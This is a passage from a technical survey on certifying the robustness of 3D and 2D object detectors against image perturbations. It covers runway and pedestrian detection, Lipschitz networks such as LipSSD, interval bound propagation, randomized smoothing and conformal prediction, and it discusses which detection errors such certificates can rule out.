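Recent studies test 3D detectors instead of certifying them. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attack lidar detectors and find that anchor-free ones have poor robustness. They add that even such studies are few and cover only older models. For bird's-eye-view detectors, *RESBev* (2026) measures robustness to corrupted images on the nuScenes driving dataset, and *NCGR* (2026) tests robustness to cameras misaligned by up to 15° and 0.1 m.

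Using COMMIT's method to certify robustness to a misplaced camera would take a lot of computation. A camera's position and orientation have six parameters, so dividing the range of each into only ten intervals would produce a million cells per camera.

### Certifying a position instead of a box

A landing system needs the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, certify this directly. Their method returns a set of poses that must contain the camera's true pose, meaning its position and its roll, pitch and yaw angles. It applies reachability analysis to the camera's geometry. This analysis computes a set containing every output a system can produce from a given set of inputs. The method uses no neural network, so network size does not limit it.

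The method needs the shape of a target, such as a runway number, and a black-and-white image from an event camera, which reliably picks up edges. It works as follows:

1. Before the flight, it divides the range of possible poses into boxes. For each box, it computes every pixel that the target could cover.
2. During the flight, it discards each box whose pixels can't account for the target in the image.
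3. It shrinks the remaining boxes by using the target's corners. A corner's place in the image depends almost linearly on the pose, so the pixels that might contain the corner put linear constraints on the pose.

The resulting set is larger when the target is farther away. With the 250-pixel focal length that Ladner and colleagues use, a marking 12 m wide appears 30 pixels wide from 100 m and 10 pixels wide from 300 m. If the measured width can be wrong by one pixel, the distance lies between 97 and 103 m for the marking at 100 m and between 273 and 333 m for the marking at 300 m, even if the camera's angles are known exactly.

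The method's certified set contained the true pose in every test, which used 100 simulated poses for each of three runway markings and 138 real images of a road sign.

| Target | Average share of the pose range left | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Runway number 30, simulated | 0.16% | 2.8 s |
| Letter R, simulated | 0.30% | 2.1 s |
| Runway stripes, simulated | 0.64% | 2.1 s |
| Road sign, raw images | 5.54% | 3.4 s |
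| Road sign, images with noise removed | 1.17% | 2.1 s |

These percentages are volumes in six dimensions, which makes the sets look smaller than they are. If a set with 0.16% of the volume were equally narrow in every dimension, it would still span 34% of each parameter's range. The simulated distances run from 50 to 350, so the set would cover a range of about 100 in distance. The real sets are probably narrower in some dimensions and wider in others, but Ladner and colleagues don't give an error bound for each parameter.

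The guarantee assumes that the target is clearly visible and that noise never removes pixels from its edges. Fog or a vandalised sign could violate these assumptions. The method also requires the target's shape in advance, so it can locate a runway marking or a road sign but not a pedestrian.

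## Can detectors be trained or built to be easier to certify?

Brückner and colleagues made their runway detector much faster to verify by replacing max pooling with average pooling, with only a mild effect on its precision. Engineers can also train a detector so that its bounds stay narrow, limit how strongly its layers react to any change in the image, or train it on noisy images so that smoothing works better.

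### Two networks with the same output

The tightness of a bound depends on a network's weights as well as on the function that it computes. The tiny network in the earlier example predicted the left edge of a box from a brightness change $b$ between −1 and 1:

$$z_0=100+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b+0.5)-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b).$$

The edge really lies between 100 and 105, but plain intervals gave 90 to 115. A different network gives exactly the same output for every $b$:

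$$z_0=105-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(b+0.5)\big).$$

Here the inner neuron lies between 0 and 1.5, so the outer one lies between 0 and 0.5, and plain intervals give the exact range, 100 to 105. The two networks have the same ordinary training loss, since it depends only on their outputs. Certified training also penalises wide bounds, so the second network has a lower loss.

### Penalising the worst case

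At each training step, the program propagates an interval of values for each pixel through the network, along with the image. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), the rule for a layer with weights $W$ is to multiply the interval's centre by $W$ and its half-width by $|W|$, the absolute values of the weights. The program then calculates the loss from the worst values in the output intervals.

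The loss for a detector such as SSD has two parts, one for the class scores and one for the box offsets. Suppose that on the clean image a candidate has a raw score of 2 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "background". The ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.31. If the intervals are 1 to 3 for "pedestrian" and 0 to 2 for "background", the worst case is a score of 1 for "pedestrian" and 2 for "background", and the loss rises to 1.31.

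For the box, suppose the correct offset is 0.2 and the network predicts 0.15, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.4. The worst value is −0.1, the end farther from the target, which increases the error from 0.05 to 0.3. SSD's box loss is quadratic for small errors, so the loss grows 36-fold.

Most candidate boxes match no object. For these, the worst case is the highest score that any object class could reach, so training also lowers this score for boxes that an attacker might turn into false detections.

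This loss is pessimistic because it allows a separate perturbation for every candidate and every offset, while an attacker has to choose one for the whole image. It also leaves out NMS. An engineer could replace the offset part with the exact worst-case IoU, which is a minimum over a small number of boxes and has a usable gradient almost everywhere. A certificate for the final list of detections would still need one of the arguments about suppression.

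### A certified runway detector

In *Towards Certified Object Detectors*, Nirala and Sarkar (2025) applied certified training to runway detection. They used interval bound propagation to train and certify the detector against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The detector, which Lébé and colleagues describe as a modified YOLOv2, takes 128 × 128 pixel crops from the LARD dataset as input.

Brückner and colleagues count this work among the methods that handle only toy models. They say these methods don't support anchors, heads that predict at several scales, or the non-linear conversion from offsets to boxes. A standard YOLOv2 has anchors and a non-linear conversion, so the modifications probably removed or simplified them.

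The crops also make the task easier. A runway 40 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image stays 40 pixels wide in a crop, but shrinks to 5 pixels if the whole image is resized to 128 pixels. Noémie Cohen and colleagues found in their runway experiments that small boxes are the hardest to certify. A complete landing system would need another component to decide where to crop, and the certificate doesn't cover that component.

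The method is "branch-free", meaning it never splits the problem into cases. Interval propagation alone takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network, while IoUCert can take minutes per image at this input size. A detector that can still be certified with interval propagation alone could therefore be checked on every camera frame during a landing. That check would only show that the output is stable under perturbations of the current frame, because no ground-truth box is available in flight.

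The main open question is how much this reduces accuracy. Lébé and colleagues report neither the detector's certified rate nor its clean accuracy, and they say this kind of formal verification cannot yet be applied to large detectors and datasets.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

Another approach controls the sensitivity of the network directly. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $r$ changes its output by at most $Lr$. Suppose the pedestrian's score is 0.8, the score threshold is 0.5 and $L$ is 1. No perturbation smaller than 0.3 can then push the score below the threshold. In general the certified radius is

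$$r=\frac{\text{score}-\text{threshold}}{L}.$$

This certificate needs only one ordinary run of the network, but it needs a small $L$. Finding the exact constant of a deep network is intractable, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit. The constant of a convolution is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. If each of 16 layers can double a vector's length, the product is 65,536, and the radius in the example falls from 0.3 to less than 0.000005.

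Lébé and colleagues therefore built LipSSD, a version of SSD in which nearly every layer has a constant of 1. Simply capping the largest stretch would leave the layers free to shrink vectors in other directions. If each of 16 layers shrank a signal by 10%, only 19% of it would remain, which makes training difficult. LipSSD instead keeps all the stretch factors of a layer close to 1 by repeatedly applying

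$$M\leftarrow\tfrac32M-\tfrac12MM^{\top}M$$

to its weight matrix $M$. A stretch factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69 after one step, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

The designers also replaced ReLU, which discards negative values, with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups without discarding any. Most pooling layers return the $\ell_2$ length of each block instead of its maximum. One max-pooling layer remains, and its 3 × 3 windows overlap, so a single input value can appear in nine outputs and the layer's constant is √9, or 3. If every other layer had a constant of 1, the radius in the example would be 0.1 for scores that depend on this layer.

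### Why LipSSD has no certificate

LipSSD's box-offset predictor has no Lipschitz constraint, because it is unclear whether constrained networks can learn regression well. A guarantee on the score alone would not stop the box from drifting away from the pedestrian. LipSSD also keeps SSD's usual score threshold and NMS. Lébé and colleagues say that IoU matching, NMS and box regression make guarantees hard to obtain, and they leave certified Lipschitz detectors to future work. They know of only one earlier Lipschitz detector, which Becktor and colleagues built in 2020 for a two-class maritime dataset, and it has no certificates either.

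NMS may be a smaller problem than box movement. In the street image, candidate A scores 0.90 and the badly placed candidate D scores 0.25. With $L$ = 1, a perturbation of size $r$ can lower A's score by at most $r$ and raise D's by at most $r$, so D can't overtake A while $r$ is below 0.325. If the boxes stayed where they were, NMS could then delete A only in favour of B, which is just as good. The same limits apply to every candidate's score, and the methods for worst-case IoU and for NMS can use such limits from any source. However, there is still no useful limit on how far the boxes can move.

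An accurate detector doesn't necessarily need a very sensitive box head. When the 40 × 100 pixel pedestrian moved by one pixel, the image changed by an $\ell_2$ distance of 12.2, so the box's edges have to move only 0.08 pixels per unit of distance to follow it. Even if the coat differed from the background by only five grey levels, about 2 pixels per unit would be enough, and an attack of size 0.36 would then move an edge by at most about 0.7 pixels. These figures are the minimum sensitivity the task requires, and it isn't yet clear whether training can find a network close to that minimum.

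### How LipSSD withstands attacks

Lébé and colleagues tested the detector with up to six attacks, each with full access to the network. The table gives mAP@50 in per cent. SLipSSD is a variant that rescales each convolution's output, which improves accuracy but allows a larger Lipschitz constant.

| Dataset and $\ell_2$ budget | Model | Clean | Attack on box loss | Fabrication | Vanishing | Lowest under any attack |
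|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | SSD | 78.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 16.4 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 7.0 |
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | LipSSD | 56.6 | 33.2 | 41.4 | 37.4 | 16.6 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | SSD | 79.8 | 27.5 | 21.1 | 32.7 | 20.9 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | LipSSD | 76.8 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 75.9 | 65.3 |
| LARD, 1.0 | SSD | 95.1 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 1.6 |
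| LARD, 1.0 | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 15.4 | 34.8 | 24.4 | 15.4 |
| LARD, 1.0 | LipSSD | 94.8 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 20.3 |

Spread evenly, the budget is about 1.5 grey levels per value on Pascal VOC and 0.14 on the much larger KITTI and LARD images. The LARD attacks used 1,000 of the roughly 52,000 test images.

The gains are large, and they extend to the attack on the box loss even though the box head is unconstrained, presumably because both heads share the constrained backbone. But a stronger attack could lower every figure, so the results are only upper bounds on what a certificate could prove. On the LARD sample, for example, no valid certificate at a radius of 1.0 could guarantee LipSSD an mAP above 20.3%.

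LipSSD does much worse on LARD than on KITTI at the same budget, and object size probably explains part of the difference. LARD images usually contain one very small runway. If it covers 20 × 20 pixels, an attacker using the whole budget there can change each of its 1,200 colour values by about seven grey levels. KITTI images often contain several objects, many of them larger, and an attack on all of them has to divide the budget among them.

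The approach also worked on FCOS, a detector without anchors. On LARD, the Lipschitz version's lowest mAP under attack was 37.4%, compared with 2.2% for the ordinary version, but clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.8%. On KITTI, the lowest mAP under attack rose from 35.1% to 69.0%, and clean accuracy fell by four points.

Lébé and colleagues also combined SLipSSD with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. They used two attacks in training and tested at a budget of 5.0 on Pascal VOC. Against those two attacks, the combination did slightly worse than an adversarially trained SSD (13.2% versus 16.8%, and 31.9% versus 33.3%). It did better, by 1.6 to 15.3 points, against all four attacks that were not used to train either model. This is some evidence that the constraint protects against unanticipated changes, which a certificate would have to prove.

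### Training on noise

Chiang and colleagues needed a denoiser because their YOLOv3 had not been trained on noisy images. The alternative is to train the detector on images with the smoothing noise added, as Jeremy Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter did for their classifiers. The same proof would apply to the retrained detector, and each of the 2,000 runs per image could skip the denoiser.

Noise training could also help with the main obstacle to a certificate, which is that the detector must find an object in enough of the noisy copies (about 95% in the COCO experiments). Training on noise directly rewards the detector for finding the object in more copies, and an increase from 90% to 96% could be enough to certify a box that might otherwise vanish. But those experiments only compare YOLOv3 with and without a denoiser, so they don't show whether a noise-trained detector would do better.

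### What each approach gives up

Denoising is the only one of these approaches that leaves the trained detector unchanged. Noise training can start from pretrained weights, since it changes only the images. Certified training can too, but the pretrained weights may not help much. Intervals widen so quickly in an ordinary network that training has to change the weights substantially before the bounds become useful.

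LipSSD can't use ordinary pretrained weights because they break the orthogonality constraint. Lébé and colleagues suggest that this may reduce its clean accuracy. LipSSD scores 22 points below SSD on Pascal VOC and at most three points below it on KITTI and LARD. They think Pascal VOC may need larger models or a backbone pretrained under the same constraint. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD, but the finished detector runs just as fast because its weights fit into ordinary convolutions.

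A Lipschitz constraint also restricts the choice of detector. Lébé and colleagues ruled out transformers because constraining their attention layers is an open problem. They also found the region pooling of two-stage detectors and some modules of recent YOLO models hard to control.

Designers can partly choose how much accuracy to trade for robustness. In LipSSD, the training loss multiplies the class scores by a temperature $\tau$ before comparing them. To give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8 against one rival class, the two raw scores must differ by 1.39 at $\tau$ = 1 but only by 0.14 at $\tau$ = 10. A higher temperature lets the network fit difficult images with smaller differences between scores, but an attacker can reverse those differences with a smaller perturbation, a tenth as large at $\tau$ = 10 as at $\tau$ = 1.

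Networks can also be made easier to verify by making them much smaller. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes two image-classifying transformers that the α,β-CROWN team kept shallow and narrow, with two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The team trained both on attacked images and added an interval loss, with a weight of 0.01, for one of them. The model with the interval loss correctly labels 62.2% of images on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the other labels 59.8%, while ordinary convolutional networks commonly exceed 90%. The two models also differ in depth, patch size and the strength of the attacks used in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interval loss.

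## Which detection errors can a certificate rule out?

A certificate rules out only errors that would violate the property it proves, and the published methods prove different properties. In the formulas below, $D(x')$ is the detector's final list of detections for a perturbed image $x'$, and $g$ and $c$ are an object's ground-truth box and label. Each formula must hold for every $x'$ in the perturbation set.

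### Vanished objects

To rule out a vanished object, it is enough that

$$\text{there is a box } b\in D(x')\text{ with }\mathrm{IoU}(b,g)\ge s,$$

where $s$ is small, such as 0.1, and the label doesn't matter. Chiang and colleagues, Brückner and colleagues and Liu and colleagues all prove more than this, because they also require the right label and a higher IoU. Their proofs hold, respectively, for a smoothed detector, for images with one object, and for all but a small share of random perturbations.

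A stronger property is harder to prove, and a failed proof doesn't identify the error. Liu and colleagues count an object as having disappeared whenever no box with the right label reaches the IoU threshold. If the threshold were 0.5 and the street detector returned only candidate D, whose IoU with the pedestrian is 0.48, they would count the pedestrian as having disappeared even though the detector had found the pedestrian.

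*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) gives a narrower guarantee against a different attacker, who places one small printed patch somewhere in the scene. For a certified object, the system either detects at least part of it or raises an alert. An ordinary detector supplies the boxes, and a second network estimates which parts of the image contain objects. If the second network finds an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alert.

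The second network computes each of its features from a region of only 33 × 33 pixels. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels can therefore affect at most 8 × 8 of the 48 × 48 features. For every patch position, the certification procedure sets the affected scores to zero, the lowest value they can take, and checks whether enough evidence for the object remains.

With YOLOv4 as the detector, Xiang and Mittal certified 24.6% of objects on Pascal VOC against patches far from the object, but only 7.5% against patches on it. On the KITTI driving images, the figures were 30.6% and 2.1%. The system also raised false alerts on 4.0% of clean VOC images and 1.7% of clean KITTI images. The false-alert rates matter because a system that always raised an alert would satisfy the guarantee. An attacker may also be able to trigger alerts on purpose, which the guarantee does not prevent.

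### What an IoU threshold allows

To rule out the case where a detector's only box for an object is displaced, a certificate must prove the basic property that some box has label $c$ and an IoU of at least $t$ with $g$. The same three methods prove this, but how useful the result is in practice depends on $t$.

If a box keeps its size but shifts sideways, its IoU with the true box stays at or above $t$ as long as it moves by at most $(1-t)/(1+t)$ of its width, which is one third at $t = 0.5$. If the box instead loses height from the top or bottom, it can shrink to a fraction $t$ of its true height before its IoU falls below $t$.

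A driving system might estimate an object's distance from the height of its box. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian who is 1.7 m tall and appears 100 pixels tall is 1,000 × 1.7/100 = 17 m away. If the box is only half as tall as it should be, the estimate doubles to 34 m. The table gives the range of errors for this pedestrian, whose true box is 40 pixels wide. These figures illustrate the geometry and were not measured on a real detector.

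| IoU threshold | Largest sideways shift | The same shift at 17 m | Possible distance estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.3 pixels | 23 cm | 8.5 to 34 m |
| 0.7 | 7.1 pixels | 12 cm | 11.9 to 24.3 m |
| 0.9 | 2.1 pixels | 4 cm | 15.3 to 18.9 m |
| 0.95 | 1.0 pixel | 2 cm | 16.2 to 17.9 m |

The same threshold of 0.5 allows a harmless sideways error of 23 cm and a dangerous distance error of 17 m. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 m/s², so it needs about 14 m to stop. If it starts braking when the estimated distance to a pedestrian is 20 m, but the boxes are only half the correct height, the true distance is 10 m. The car then hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h, even though every frame has a valid certificate.

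An engineer can often avoid this problem without a better detector by certifying the distance directly. Suppose a method proves that each edge of the pedestrian's box stays within 7 pixels of its true position. The box must then be between 86 and 114 pixels tall, so the distance estimate must lie between 14.9 and 19.8 m. Converting the edge limits to a worst-case IoU of 0.56 discards this height information, and the IoU alone allows distances from 9.5 to 30 m.

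### Boxes that must contain the whole object

In a landing system, the next stage crops the image to the detected box and looks for the runway's corners. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* puts the minimum for reliable positioning at three visible corners. Suppose a runway's two near corners lie on the bottom edge of a true box 100 pixels tall. A predicted box that stops one pixel short has an IoU of 0.99, but cuts off both corners and leaves only two. (A real system can add a margin before cropping.)

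This difference has a large effect on measured performance. In the same runway experiments, an ordinary YOLOv5 detector's mAP fell from 96.9% to 0.8% when a predicted box also had to contain the entire true box to count as correct.

Limits on the edges can certify containment too, and the check is simpler than the one for IoU:

$$\overline z_0\le g_0,\quad \overline z_1\le g_1,\quad \underline z_2\ge g_2,\quad \underline z_3\ge g_3.$$

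The box's edges must never move inside the object. For the pedestrian whose edges are uncertain by 7 pixels, adding a 7-pixel margin on every side guarantees containment. But the enlarged box can measure up to 68 × 128 pixels, which lowers the worst-case IoU from 0.56 to 0.46. It would therefore fail certification at an IoU threshold of 0.5, even though the landing system needs a box that contains the whole object.

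### Wrong labels

The basic property guarantees one box with the right label, but a second box on the same person could still have the label "cyclist". Many versions of NMS would keep both, because they compare only boxes with the same label. To rule this out, we need

$$\text{every } b\in D(x')\text{ with }\mathrm{IoU}(b,g)\ge t\text{ has label } c.$$

An empty list satisfies this formula, so it is useful only together with the basic property.

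Chiang and colleagues' certificate guarantees that a certified detection keeps its label, but the detector may still add a box with a different label in another slot. Brückner and colleagues require exactly one box with the right class, which rules out the cyclist box if the deployed detector returns only its top-scoring box. Liu and colleagues use an adapted check for wrong labels, but it can also reject a correct box around a neighbouring object of another class.

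Xiang and Mittal argue that wrong labels are often less serious than missed objects, since a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian can still stop. Where the label matters, as with traffic signs, they suggest passing the detected region to a separate, robust classifier. An ordinary classifier certificate could then cover the label, but it would have to hold for every crop the attacker can produce by moving the box, as well as every change to the pixels inside it.

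### Invented objects

To rule out invented objects, a certificate must prove something about every box in the list:

$$\text{for every } b\in D(x')\text{ there is a real object } j\text{ with }\mathrm{IoU}(b,g_j)\ge s.$$

The basic property can't provide this, since a detector could add any number of arbitrary boxes and still satisfy it.

Certified precision limits the number of wrong boxes, but only loosely. The COCO results of Chiang and colleagues imply that, at an objectness threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector returns about 23 boxes per 100 real objects on clean images, of which 2 are wrong. Under attack, it may return up to 38 boxes, of which only 11 are certifiably correct, so up to 27 could be wrong. At a threshold of 0.1, up to 131 could be wrong under attack, compared with 25 on clean images.

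With a lower threshold, the certificate thus permits many more invented objects. It also barely restricts their positions. When detections are binned by label and location, it can show that an extra "pedestrian" might appear in a certain ninth of the image, but not where in that ninth.

The adapted check by Liu and colleagues does cover invented objects, but it depends on complete annotations. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) found COCO images in which annotators had boxed some members of a group individually, boxed the whole group as well, and left many members unmarked. The check would count a correct box around an unmarked person as an invented object.

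### Counting a crowd

Under the strongest property, each real object has its own output box with the correct label and an IoU of at least $t$, and there are no extra boxes. This rules out all the errors above and guarantees the correct number of boxes. Brückner and colleagues use the one-object case of this property as their definition of a correct output.

Certifying each object separately can still give a lower limit on the number of boxes returned if $t$ is high enough. If one box has an IoU of at least $t$ with two people's true boxes, then by the triangle inequality for 1 − IoU, those true boxes must have an IoU of at least $2t-1$ with each other. At $t$ = 0.7, this is 0.4, so if the detector satisfies the property for ten people and no two of their true boxes have an IoU of 0.4 or more, it must return at least ten boxes. At $t$ = 0.5, the argument gives no such limit, which is why a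 single box could cover two pedestrians standing side by side in the earlier example.

In denser crowds, NMS itself can make the right count impossible, because it deletes one of any two correct boxes that overlap too much.

Median smoothing can certify a count even when it can't certify any positions. The slots in a bin fill up in order, so the third slot contains a box exactly when the bin has at least three boxes, whichever objects they belong to. In the earlier example, an occasional lamp-post detection spoiled every slot's coordinates, but every noisy copy still filled three slots, and 200 of the 2,000 filled a fourth. No attack within the radius can therefore make the smoothed detector return fewer than three boxes or more than four, up to the sampling error. This might be enough for a system that only monitors crowd size, even though the boxes could be in the wrong places.

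Liu and colleagues' joint guarantee can weaken with each extra object. Their 100 COCO images contain about five objects each. If separate samples support a guarantee covering 98% of perturbations for each object, the union bound allows up to 10% of perturbations to fall outside the guarantee for at least one of five objects. Using the same output region for all five would avoid much of this weakening, because the exceptions would then be mostly the same perturbations for each object.

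The following table compares what the methods establish when a certificate succeeds.

| Error | Chiang and colleagues | Brückner and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Xiang and Mittal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanished object | ruled out for the smoothed detector | ruled out in single-object images | ruled out for most random perturbations | partly detected, or an alert |
| Only a displaced box | ruled out up to the IoU threshold | ruled out up to the IoU threshold | ruled out up to the IoU threshold, for most random perturbations | possible |
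| Wrong label | fixed for the certified box, but extra boxes possible | ruled out if the detector returns only its top box | adapted check, with exceptions | possible |
| Invented object | number limited | ruled out if the detector returns only its top box | adapted check, with exceptions | possible |
| Wrong count | lower and upper limits | ruled out for one object if the detector returns only its top box | no direct limit from the basic property | possible |

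### What no local certificate covers

All of these certificates are local, meaning each applies to one image and a set of changes to it. If the detector misses an object in the unperturbed image, there is no correct detection to protect. At its loosest threshold, the smoothed YOLOv3 misses 62% of COCO objects before any attack. Certified recall includes these misses because it divides by all the real objects. Brückner and colleagues tested only images that the detector already handled correctly, so their results exclude such misses.

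Most images a deployed detector receives will also differ from those in the test set. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) defines the conditions under which a runway detector should work, known as its operational design domain. These include distances from 280 to 6,000 m, a range of approach angles, and limits on the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. Dividing the distance into steps of 10 m and each angle into steps of 1° would produce about 360 million combinations for a single runway. Even these steps are coarse, since turning the camera by 1° moves the scene by about 15 pixels in the paper's images. The dataset has about 110,000 images across 260 airports.

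A certificate also doesn't cover changes outside its perturbation set. Bougacha and colleagues consider only optimal weather, partly because some of their image sources can't simulate night or bad weather. A proof about brightness on such an image gives no guarantee for fog. Norm balls exclude patches. Changing each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 patch by half the brightness scale moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of 28, while Chiang and colleagues certify only up to a distance of 0.36.

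Errors can also build up over frames, even when each frame has a certificate. Suppose the detector guarantees an IoU of 0.9 for the pedestrian at 17 m. The box may be right in one frame and 10% too short in the next, which moves the estimated distance from 17 to 18.9 m. At ten frames per second, the pedestrian seems to move away at 19 m/s. A tracker that averages over many frames would reduce this error, but an attacker could make the error grow slowly enough to pass as real movement.

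Small failure rates also add up over time. If random noise made a detector lose an object in 2% of frames independently, it would find the object in all of 100 consecutive frames only 13% of the time. A tracker can usually fill in one missing frame, but not if the cause persists, as a printed patch does. Xiang and Mittal consider only single frames, but they suggest extending the method to video, where they expect information from earlier frames to help.

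### Average guarantees for new images

Conformal prediction deals with images that nobody has checked, but it gives a different kind of guarantee. It uses a set of labelled calibration images to decide how cautious a detector's output must be, for example how much to enlarge each box. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration image $i$, between 0 and 1, when the amount of caution is $\lambda$. In its simplest form, the method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

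$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+1\right)\le\alpha.$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. If that image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its expected loss is at most $\alpha$.

SeqCRC, a method by Andéol and colleagues, extends this idea to a whole detector. It first chooses a score threshold, then a margin for the boxes and a rule for giving each box a set of possible labels. It calibrates the margin and the label rule with a slightly stricter score threshold than the deployed detector uses, which preserves the guarantee even though the margin and labels depend on which boxes pass the threshold.

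They calibrated on 2,500 COCO images and tested on another 2,500. With a target of 10% for the combined localization and label loss, the measured losses stayed at or very near their targets. But the size of the output depended heavily on how the method paired predictions with real objects. These are the best results for the DETR detector under three pairing rules:

| Pairing rule | Boxes per image | Average enlargement | Labels per box |
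|---|---|---|---|
| By position | 26.4 | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| By label | 26.4 | 15.2 times | 1.04 |
| By both | 26.4 | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

"Enlargement" means the square root of the area ratio, so a value of 2 would double both sides of a box. The paper's headline comparison includes an enlargement of 1.06 and a label set size of 1.04, but the table shows that these come from different pairing rules. With the combined rule, each box has almost nine possible labels out of COCO's 80. When Andéol and colleagues relaxed the target to 20%, the combined rule gave an enlargement of 1.04 and about one label per box.

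The method controls only missed objects, insufficient coverage and missing labels. It doesn't penalize invented boxes, which partly explains why it keeps 26 boxes per image. Its strictest loss for the number of boxes requires at least as many boxes as real objects but sets no upper limit. In one test image, the output included a good box for each of two zebras and a larger box around both. Developers may have used the COCO validation images to choose the models, so the calibration images may not be fully independent of the detector.

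The guarantee limits only the average error over the distribution of images. If night-time images made up 4% of that distribution, a detector could fail completely on all of them and still meet a 5% target, provided it did well enough by day. Andéol and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the result for each image without further assumptions.

The runway study applies conformal prediction to the containment problem. It measures how far each edge of the predicted box falls short of the true box on calibration images, then adds a margin large enough for most of them. The target is for the box to contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. Each edge may therefore fall short in at most 7.5% of cases, so that by the union bound at least one of the four falls short in at most 30%. In tests, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, with average margins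 of 7 to 12 pixels per side. YOLOv5's conformal mAP, which requires containment, rose from 0.8% to 56.9%, while its ordinary mAP fell from 96.9% to 92.7%. The remaining failures would be far too common for a landing system, and a higher target would need larger margins.

None of these conformal guarantees holds under attack, because an attacker's images don't come from the calibration distribution. For a single object, however, conformal prediction can be combined with median smoothing. Suppose the box a smoothed detector predicts on a clean image, plus a 10-pixel margin, contains the runway 95% of the time. From an attacked version of the image, median smoothing can compute limits that contain the clean box's edges, up to sampling error. We can build a new box from the outermost limit for each edge and add the same 10 pixels. If the limits are finite, this box contains the runway whenever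 the clean box plus its margin would have. The 95% average then holds under any attack within the radius, though the box is larger.

### Useful evidence or the wrong failures?

Supporters of local certificates point to failures that ordinary testing can overlook. Liu and colleagues warn that changes as small as sensor noise can make a detector miss a valid object, with potentially catastrophic results. Chiang and colleagues argue that certificates help assure users that malicious actors can't exploit a network. In a system with several stages, a proof for one component also bounds the inputs to the next. Failed proofs can be useful too, since the verifier may return a specific image for engineers to study.

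Critics can find support in the same literature. Xiang and Mittal note that the usual norm-bounded attacks change the whole image and are hard to carry out physically, whereas anyone can print a patch. Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no adversarial attacks "in the wild". Bougacha and colleagues criticize the test data, saying that the first version of LARD included unrealistic landing scenarios that make it difficult to judge how a model would perform in operation. A proof about an image from such a scenario may be correct but have little bearing on a real approach.

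The objection about physical attacks is strongest against pixel-noise certificates and weaker against proofs about brightness, blur or a moving car, because those changes happen without an attacker. If an IoU threshold is poorly chosen, engineers can use the same limits on the box edges to certify containment or distance instead. Unchecked images are a harder problem, because more proofs of the same kind would cover only a tiny part of the operating conditions. A safety case needs representative sampling for those images and separate data for rare conditions such as fog, since a good average can hide poor results in those conditions.
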